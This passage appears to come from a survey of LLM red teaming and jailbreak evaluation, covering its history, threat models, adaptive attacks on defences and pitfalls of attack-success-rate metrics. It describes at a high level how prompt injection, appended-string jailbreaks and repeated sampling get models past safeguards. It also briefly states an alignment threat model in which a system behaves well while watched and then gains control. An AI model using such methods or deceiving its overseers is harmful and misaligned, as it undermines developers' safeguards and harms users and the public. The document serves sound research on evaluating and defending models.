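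Reviewers tagged 1,000 of the conversations to see what the attackers had tried to elicit. The five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech and offensive language, violence, non-violent unethical behavior such as lying, and bullying. Researchers in the accident tradition would have recognised most of these. The instructions had encouraged such attacks by asking for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although their training data included code. When a worker asked for help with explosives or drugs, neither the worker nor the researchers could necessarily tell whether the answer would work.

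The workforce shaped the results too. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a single template for insults because they were paid per task. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The dataset is therefore good evidence that all these models could produce harmful text, but much weaker evidence of how often they did.

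### Two words from outside the laboratories

The two best-known names for attacks on language models came from software developers and from ordinary users.

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text, followed an instruction contained in the text. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took it from SQL injection, a long-established attack on databases in which a program treats a user's input as part of its own instructions. The website Hackaday (2022) was using the term by September 16.

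The company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI a few months earlier, on May 3, 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. This followed the computer security practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

The first popular target was a Twitter bot that a recruitment company had set up to reply to posts about remote work. According to Willison, users soon got it to say it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. These users seem much like the bored users who had teased Tay, but this time there was a security term for what they were doing.

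"Jailbreak" came from phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions so the owner can install unapproved apps. People applied the word to ChatGPT at once. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several methods users had found by the end of the chatbot's first day, in late November 2022. Vice compared the practice to jailbreaking an iPhone and reported that people were getting ChatGPT to produce curse words, slurs and conspiracy theories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Inverse that he had worked on jailbreaking an iPhone as a boy and that it was "very strange to be on the other side of that".

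The best-known early jailbreak came from an electrical engineering student, who posted it on Reddit in December 2022. He complained to Business Insider about over-refusal, saying that he wasn't asking for bad content and that ChatGPT's restrictions were also blocking things they probably shouldn't. By April 2023, Fortune (2023) described a small but growing community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors, and OpenAI's researchers were by then training ChatGPT against jailbreaks. A passage that Willison posted in March 2023 already used "jailbreaking" as the accepted name for these attacks.

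*Stop calling it "jailbreaking" ChatGPT* argues that the word "jailbreaking" wrongly implies a true model locked inside a fake one, since a language model has no true version to release. Willison (2024) complained that people also confused jailbreaking with prompt injection. By his test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is a prompt injection only if an application has joined a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text. The difference affects what a test should count. A successful jailbreak produces text that the model should have refused to write, while a successful injection may produce harmless text, or an action, that the wrong person ordered.

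### A field that dates itself from ChatGPT

Some researchers took up red teaming because they had watched Reddit users get around ChatGPT's safeguards. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused red teaming datasets. Many of them saw ChatGPT's release as the turning point, and one described the field as about a year and a half old, although Perez and Ganguli had published their work before ChatGPT came out.

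Twenty of the 22 thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged their work by the attack success rate (the share of harmful goals for which an attack works), how much of the space their prompts covered, and how varied the prompts were. The other two saw red teaming as detecting inappropriate content and used the same F1 score as Dinan and colleagues. Within about three years, searching for successful attacks had become the normal way to think about the task, at least among these researchers.

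The work had also narrowed in one respect, since 19 of the 22 studies studied single prompts, whereas Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers in 2022 to keep a conversation going for four turns. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming's origins in security also narrow the idea of harm. Researchers who assume that a threat is always a malicious person may overlook harms that arise without one, such as a model that treats speakers of a dialect worse than others. This criticism applies only partly to the early exercises, since Perez and colleagues tested for bias between groups and discrimination was the most common tag in Anthropic's sample. But Anthropic's workers were provoking discriminatory text on purpose, which differs from measuring how the model treats someone who didn't ask for such text.

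The sample was mostly academic, with fifteen PhD students and only three participants who worked in industry, so the interviews provide little information about red teams inside companies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) points out that the public knows very little about who does red teaming or what values guide it, even though developers present it as proof of their public responsibility and regulators rely on it.

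### The charge of security theatre

In a 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming was "security theatre", a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, including those of Perez and Ganguli, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, or what attackers should be assumed capable of. Even the definition in a US executive order didn't specify which flaws to look for. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task kept returning to whatever was easiest to break, so harder risks could go untested.

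Reporting was just as uneven. Only three of the six exercises produced public examples of the harmful behavior they found. All six uncovered problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. One reason, Feffer and colleagues suggest, is that a company's own staff may have an interest in never recommending against release, and outsiders usually have no power to prevent it. They argue that companies and officials who offer red teaming as an answer to every possible risk come close to security theatre, though they do not dismiss the practice itself.

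The research institute Data & Society had reached a similar view after watching a public event at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in August 2023. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, report that more than 2,200 people attacked models from eight developers in 50-minute sessions. The organisers had set 21 challenges in advance, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Fixed challenges are easy to judge, but they leave no room to discover problems nobody had thought of. Some participants doubted that the event counted as red teaming.

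Judges accepted about half of the submissions, but this doesn't measure how often the models failed, because participants chose which of their attempts to submit. Friedler and colleagues warn against using red teaming as a "seal of approval", since a test covers only the inputs someone tried. They also think red teaming suits questions with a yes-or-no answer much better than contested ones, such as whether a system is fair.

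Red teaming can prove that a failure is possible. In the credit card challenge, participants got a model to reveal the number more than a thousand times, but even one success would have been proof, without a representative sample or a settled definition of red teaming. In all six of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, red teaming found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is a good reason to keep doing it, but it doesn't justify concluding that a model is safe because it has been red teamed. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) still describes red teaming as an early and promising approach.

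### How much the instructions matter

Critics had complained that red teaming lacked structure but could not say how much this changed the results. In November 2026, Feffer, Qian and colleagues measured the effect of one factor, the instructions that attackers receive, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*.

An initial review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated, found that the instructions given to attackers differed along thirteen dimensions. Some of these concern the text: how specific the named risk is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples or define harm. The rest concern how the exercise is run, such as the attackers' expertise, their pay, the rules they must follow and the time they have, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the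 same kind of harm but give their attackers almost entirely different instructions.

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, including the one Anthropic had given its crowdworkers in 2022. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the levels ran from the general category, through loss of life, to one named poison. An attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version and sent each one to five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The attacking model, the attack method and the judge (another language model) stayed the same throughout.

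| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With an explicit definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without an explicit definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Names a broad category of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a subcategory | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |

Attacks succeeded 1.5 times as often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included definitions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacking model a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary and may trigger a refusal. Naming a specific harm rather than a broad category raised the success rate for psychological harm but lowered it for the other two kinds. On the largest target model, attacks aimed at a specific physical harm succeeded 5.3% of the time,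 compared with 13.9% for the broad category.

The choice of harm affected the success rate nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. From a starting rate of 17%, these would raise the rate to roughly 20% and 21%. A company that reports a lower success rate than a competitor may therefore have a safer model or have asked its red team to look for something harder to elicit. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that a success rate published without its instructions cannot be interpreted. The second conclusion is a little strong for differences of three to seven percentage points, but it holds for close comparisons between models.

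The evidence is stronger for the effects of harm type and level of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately, than for those of examples and definitions. The examples and definitions came with the five original templates, so other differences between the templates could account for part of the gap, and the effect of definitions was barely statistically significant. The main patterns reappeared when a leading commercial model served as the attacker, and again when it served as the target. All five templates were written for human attackers, but no people took part in the study, and crowdworkers may not respond to an added example or definition the way a language model does.

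## Threat models and who counts as the attacker

Feffer and colleagues found that red teams did not agree on what an attacker should be able to do. Security researchers decide this before they test anything, by writing a threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can test a claim of security without one. No defence would work against an attacker with no limits, who could rewrite the model's internal settings. A defender who doesn't state the limits can dismiss any successful attack as unfair.

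For a language model, it helps to split an attacker's capabilities into access and budget. Access is what the attacker can see and change. Budget is how many attempts and how much computing power they have, and policy reports often rank attackers this way. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), for example, the attacker has a fixed number of queries to get an answer to a harmful request.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model for an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. For example, a user might ask an assistant to make slides from several market reports, one of which an outsider controls.

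| Part | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Goal | To make the assistant leak private data, run untrusted code or delete files |
| Knowledge | Usually the user's latest message and the original text of the item to be altered |
| Access | One search result or similar item, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own standing instructions |
| Budget | A limited number of trial runs against the target model |

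Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules. If access were not limited, the attacker could rewrite the user's own instructions, and we would learn little about prompt injection from a high success rate. The attacker's budget also matters. Wallace and colleagues found that success rates rose as the attacker made more trial runs.

This attacker has one advantage over most outsiders: after a trial run, it sometimes sees everything the target did and the probability the target gave each token. Someone who plants text on a web page would rarely learn that much. If this attacker fails, an ordinary outsider will probably fail too, but its successes may overstate what an outsider could do.

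### Small changes to pictures

Threat models of this kind came to language model research through adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. Much of that work from 2013 on concerned image classifiers, after Szegedy and colleagues found that a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

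Researchers turned the discovery of adversarial examples into a game with fixed rules. The attacker receives a picture and may change each pixel only slightly. A common limit was 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attacker wins if the classifier gives the changed picture the wrong label.

Carlini and colleagues give a standard measure of how well a classifier f withstands this attacker:

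Average over pictures x of [ max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the classifier is, D measures the distance between two pictures, and ε is the limit on the change. The attacker finds the worst permitted change to each picture, but the results are averaged over an ordinary sample of pictures. The measure is therefore partly worst-case and partly average-case, like the toxicity metrics of Gehman and colleagues.

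The limit also removed the need for a judge. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels are slightly altered, so any other label is an error. Two laboratories that used the same pictures and limit could compare their results directly.

### The knocked-over stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that these rules matched no real attacker. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and could not find a convincing one. The field's favourite example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. They pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

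Real attackers have other constraints. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily to evade a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with the cropping to see the fight. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so it has no original to resemble.

Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many published defences were more vulnerable to this attack than a model with no defence, because they made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The researchers then tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which had survived many attacks that stayed within its limit on pixel changes. It failed every time when they altered the background freely and left the digit legible.

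Whether a defence is worth having depends on how common attacks are. Suppose it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by *a* percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by *b* points. It improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than a/(a + b) of all inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a comparison in which one defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This calculation measures accidents and attacks on the same scale, but it requires an estimate of how often attackers are present.

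Carlini and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the pixel limit was a poor match for real threats. They still thought it useful, because a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a freer one. But a model can also pass the restricted test and fail against a freer attacker, as the experiment with digits had shown.

### An attacker who knows the defence

The same 2019 guide says that whoever tests a defence should assume the attacker knows how it works, a rule that outlasted the pixel limit. The principle comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, but only if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

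An attack designed to defeat a particular defence is called adaptive. Carlini and colleagues considered tests without one to be "of very limited utility". Researchers had tuned the existing attacks against older defences, so a new defence might stop them by accident. For example, it might hide the signal that a search program uses to find a bad input, even though that input still works.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven defences, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did the same for thirteen more, all of which their designers had already tested. By the 2018 paper's standard, a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. That standard makes sense for testing robustness alone, but a company that wants to discourage casual attackers might value even a modest delay.

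### From wrong labels to forbidden text

In the summer of 2023, researchers from this field began studying chatbots. Nicholas Carlini, lead author of the 2019 guide, co-wrote two of the three papers that did most to bring the field's methods to chatbot research.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), the attacker could change up to 30 tokens of the input and succeeded if the chatbot's reply contained a chosen toxic word. Existing attacks worked at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot with some training against harmful output. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers tested the attacks on cases where they knew a working input existed. The attacks failed to find those inputs, so their low success rate on Vicuna was not evidence that it was safe.

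In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) assumed that the attacker was an ordinary user, who can type anything into the chat window but cannot see the model's internals or edit its earlier replies. They sorted the outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and did not score whether an answer was accurate. Their attacks on models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 taken from the companies' own red teaming. They noted that, unlike an attack on an image classifier, which causes a mistake, a jailbreak may lead a chatbot to do competently what its developers trained it not to do.

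Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a program to search for short strings that would make a chatbot comply when added to a harmful request. They counted an attack as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the task, and acknowledged that this might take human judgement. These are their results for 388 requests:

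| Model | Request alone | With any of several added strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

These figures depend on how many tries and how much time the attacker gets. On GPT-3.5 a single string succeeded 47.4% of the time, and the rate reached 86.6% only when a success with any of the strings counted. For PaLM 2 the researchers generated eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any of them complied, so its rate is not strictly comparable with the others. One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and the model complied with nearly all of them.

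By this point, limiting how much an attacker could change an input had lost its purpose. For images, this limit guaranteed that the correct label stayed the same. A chatbot's developers never want it to give instructions for a bomb, whatever the user typed, so an attack does not have to stay close to some original input. Researchers also lost their clear definition of success, so they again needed a judge to decide whether an attack had worked.

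### The user, the third party and the model

Carlini and colleagues distinguished two attackers in their 2023 paper. The first is a user who wants something the developer has forbidden. This user can type any text, however strange, because there is nobody to hide it from. The second is a third party who uses prompt injection against the user and may have to keep the text inconspicuous.

The harm also differs, since jailbreaks usually concern content that could hurt the public, while prompt injections hurt particular people, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files. A third party's success is often easier to verify, because researchers can check whether the assistant took a specific action, such as sending a forbidden email. The name of an attack doesn't always identify the attacker. For example, Wallace and colleagues also call it "direct" prompt injection when a user overrides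 the developer's instructions. Some researchers add a third possible attacker, the model itself, and ask whether its developers' controls would still work if it were trying to get around them.

This last case is close to another meaning of "threat model". Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often use the term for a route to catastrophe. For example, training might give a system a goal nobody wanted. The system behaves well while people are checking it, and they hand it more and more control until they can't take it back. This kind of threat model describes causes, and it may not include an outside attacker, access rules or a query budget.

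The two meanings of "threat model" are easy to mix up. Suppose a company reports that attackers with 100 queries each succeeded 2% of the time. If a security researcher asked for the threat model, a description of those attackers would be enough. An alignment researcher asking the same question might want to know how a successful attack could lead to a disaster, which the 2% figure doesn't measure.

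In the introduction to their 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues move quickly from jailbreaks to the belief of some alignment researchers that advanced models could threaten humanity's existence. They write that if those researchers are right, an attack that made such a model misaligned "even once would be devastating". In their experiments, however, an attack succeeded if it made the model produce a toxic word, and making a chatbot swear does not give it a dangerous goal. Carlini and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and they cited present-day security risks as a separate reason for the work. But a reader who assumes that "misaligned" means the same thing throughout the paper could mistake the attacks' success rates for evidence about catastrophe.

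### Harder problems or simpler ones

Early in 2025, two groups of researchers warned that work on chatbots was repeating the failures of earlier work on images, under worse conditions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of work had not solved even the problem of attacks that alter an image's pixels. With chatbots, researchers can't say exactly what counts as harmful, or even what counts as an attack. For example, a user who gets a chatbot to repeat a harmful sentence has produced harmful text but has not found a new weakness.

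The problems are also harder to solve than they were for image classifiers. A program attacking an image classifier can adjust pixels by tiny amounts and measure whether each adjustment helps. With text, it has to change a whole token at a time, which makes the search much less efficient, and in early 2025 people still found better attacks than programs did. The best method for training image classifiers to resist attacks depends on having a strong automatic attack, so developers can't rely on it for language models.

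Researchers often use a second language model to judge test results. If a defence contains the same judge and blocks whatever it flags, the defence automatically gets a perfect score. Other researchers may also be unable to repeat a test, because companies update their chatbots without notice.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies, including that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that average behaviour may have improved, but think worst-case security has barely changed. They ask researchers to state whether a paper studies a real vulnerability or aims at scientific understanding, and recommend small, formal problems for papers that aim at understanding.

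Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) develop that recommendation in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, arguing that current tests mix up what a model should refuse with how firmly it refuses. For instance, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some models reproduce such text without any attack because nobody trained them not to, so a poor score may reflect a design choice.

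Schwinn and colleagues propose narrower tests. One could measure only whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs, which a program can detect. In another, developers could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a hidden trigger. The tester would then know that a working input exists and would not need a judge to recognise success. The researchers also want academics to work mainly on open models, which do not change between experiments.

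This nearly brings back the toy problem that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the danger, noting that image defences that did well within the pixel limit sometimes failed against a simple colour change. But the 2018 criticism targeted researchers who presented a toy problem as security. A test with a hidden key is a good way to compare search programs, provided nobody uses the result to claim that a chatbot is safe to release.

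### Twelve defences, tested again

Schwinn and colleagues predicted that few outsiders would retest defences for language models, because the work had become so expensive. Eight months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Because the team included researchers from large laboratories, the prediction may still hold for smaller ones.

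Against one defence, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when they came from a fixed list and 96% of the time when a search adapted them to the defence's responses. Against another defence, MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results therefore rule out strong claims of security, but they don't show how much misuse a defence prevents in daily use.

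They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. For each case in a selected set, at least one participant succeeded, whereas the automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

Programs have since caught up. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack methods by recombining and tuning more than 30 earlier ones. With full access to one of OpenAI's open safety filters, the best new method got 32 of 40 dangerous requests past it, compared with 19 for the best earlier method. The paper argues that every new defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated attack. By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues had reported that GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red teamers in scenarios from a 2025 competition. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model against prompt injection at the time, though Wallace and colleagues say that robustness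 "remains far from solved".

Some defences outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used an ordinary program to check each reply before the user saw it. Failing to find a successful attack is only weak evidence that the next attacker will fail too. The task also suits such a program, which can find a known secret in a reply much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice.

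*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports a low attack success rate against a defence outside the model. The rate fell from 4.2% to 2.6% under adaptive attack. Gilmer and colleagues had warned about such results, because a stronger attacker should not do worse, and when it does the test may be incomplete. With a sample of three, the drop could also be due to chance.

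Researchers now widely accept the rule itself. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims".

### Attackers who hold a conversation

Stronger attackers are not necessarily more typical. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 workshop talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argued that research had focused disproportionately on worst-case attackers with advanced search methods and had mostly ignored a very common kind of attacker, who keeps talking to the chatbot over several turns. The talk accepted that worst-case studies are sometimes useful, but questioned whether the jailbreaks they find matter for real safety problems.

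Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same complaint about stop signs seven years earlier, and it could still be made about several threat models from 2026. *AISA* (2026) assumes an attacker with enough computing power to develop attacks on their own models, but says the most common attacker writes prompts by hand or copies them from online forums. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes its setting as the dominant real-world risk, yet excludes multi-turn conversations. In November, *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) called its threat model "realistic" and allowed the attacker only one message to the target.

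Testing only single messages is practical because it takes fewer resources and other researchers can reuse the messages exactly, whereas each turn of a conversation depends on the model's previous reply. But an attacker who gets a refusal can try again in the same chat, and a test that stops after one message doesn't measure what happens next.

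## The attack success rate and what it counts

Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate (ASR). A researcher has to make five choices before computing an ASR, including how many tries the attacker gets.

| Choice | What the researcher decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base requests | Which harmful goals to test | 100 requests, including one for a phishing website |
| Attack | How to alter each request before the model reads it | Add a string of text to the end |
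| System configuration | Which model to test, and with what settings | A chatbot with its usual standing instructions |
| Judge | Who or what decides whether an answer counts as a success | A second language model |
| Combining rule | How to turn several attempts at one request into a single result | Count a success if any of 50 answers passes the judge |

With n base requests and up to K answers to each, the usual calculation is:

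ASR = (1/n) × (the number of requests for which the judge passes at least one of the K answers)

The result is a share of goals, not of attacks. Suppose an attacker has four harmful requests and tries each one ten times. One request works every time, another works once, and the other two never work. Eleven of the 40 attempts succeeded, or 27.5%, but the ASR is 50% because the attacker reached two of the four goals. (The toxicity probability in RealToxicityPrompts has the same form, with 25 tries per prompt.)

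*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the name "attack success rate" misleading for this reason. Researchers also use the name inconsistently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the share of individual answers that break the rules, which would be 27.5% in the example.

Even the more specific term "Top-1" has two meanings. Some researchers count a request as a success if any variant of the attack works on it, while others compute a rate for each variant and report the highest. If three variants each work on a different third of the requests, counting any success gives 100% and reporting the best variant gives 33%.

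Real attacks show similar gaps. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested variants of two attacks on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 harmful requests.

| Attack | Variants | Average variant | Best variant | Any variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

They ask researchers to publish all three rates because the best variant's rate alone overstates how well the attack usually works and understates how many requests are vulnerable to it. The "any variant" rate can only rise as researchers add variants, so it means little without the number of variants.

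### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, use a medical trial to illustrate the problem of comparison. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, a doctor has to generalise to patients outside the trial and accept three-year survival as a good measure of "better". If the researchers had followed patients on the new treatment for only two years, the comparison would be worthless, however many patients took part.

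Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities that the rates estimate must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. To state what a rate estimates, they define a threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion, which specifies exactly which answers count as undesirable.
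- The distribution of goals, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the tested ones represent.
- The conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The conditions are close to what security researchers mean by a threat model. The other two parts, the success criterion and the population of goals, describe what the researcher wants to measure. A judge only approximates the criterion, and a list of 100 requests only approximates the population. A precise criterion can also be irrelevant to safety. For example, a researcher could define an undesirable answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly.

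### One per cent, 392 times

A comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023 fails the first condition. They tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, the search for added strings that Zou and colleagues introduced, and concluded that their method was more effective.

GCG got one answer per request. The new method left the request unchanged and sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer to send to the judge.

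If each answer independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K answers is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a request that succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

| Chance of success per answer | 1 answer | 50 answers | 392 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 92.3% | Almost 100% |

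The 0.89 is therefore an estimate of how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, and the 0.31 is an estimate of how often a single answer does. Nobody can tell from these two numbers which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which Huang and colleagues would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces for each request as it searches.

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of the model, with 49 answers to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random.

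The success rate over many tries can rise while the single-answer rate stays the same. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80. Both its single-answer rate and its rate over 49 tries are 20%. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the single-answer rate is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries. More randomness moved the real models some way towards this second pattern. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more requests had some chance of succeeding.

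### Asking again without an attack

If repeating a request is enough to raise the success rate, an attack should have to do better than repetition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods across eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per request. But they gave the unmodified requests only one attempt, and Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of them.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 requests, unmodified, 50 times each with the randomness set high, and got an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 0.88, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 0.83 and 0.88 are not directly comparable because different judges scored them, although they expect the judges to agree on most answers.

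A similar experiment shows why the caution about judges matters. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, this time with an ordinary amount of randomness. With one answer per request, the ASR was zero under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under a word list used only to detect refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model with detailed scoring instructions. Some of the answers that passed were incoherent text with words from the request. In a manual check that Nguyen and colleagues describe as informal, the rate was about 42%.

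The increase from zero to about 40% or 50% suggests that a refusal on the first try is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing. But half of the 100% attack success rate measured with the word list probably came from classification mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues resampled with more randomness, which could produce even more incoherent text, so their 0.83 may be somewhat too high.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the Vicuna model. One scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, and the other scored 32% with a single answer. When both were allowed up to five answers, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The first attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

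Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose including the number of tries in the metric's name, as in ASR@1 or ASR@1000. They too found two attacks whose ranking reversed with more tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that did worse on one try was ahead by the fifteenth.

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues estimate the result from a smaller number of tries, n:

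ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. It is small when many requests have a chance close to zero, and the success rate then climbs slowly with more tries. For example, if an attack reaches 60% of goals in 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%, in 1,000 tries. In tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula assumes that every try is independent, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from each refusal. A fitted α also applies only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and it is affected by the judge's errors.

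### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Two rates can estimate the same quantity and still mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on each model. Let α now stand for the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. With one answer per request, the ASR will on average be:

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

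Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The two error rates in the table follow from the numbers in this example.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real successes recognised (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
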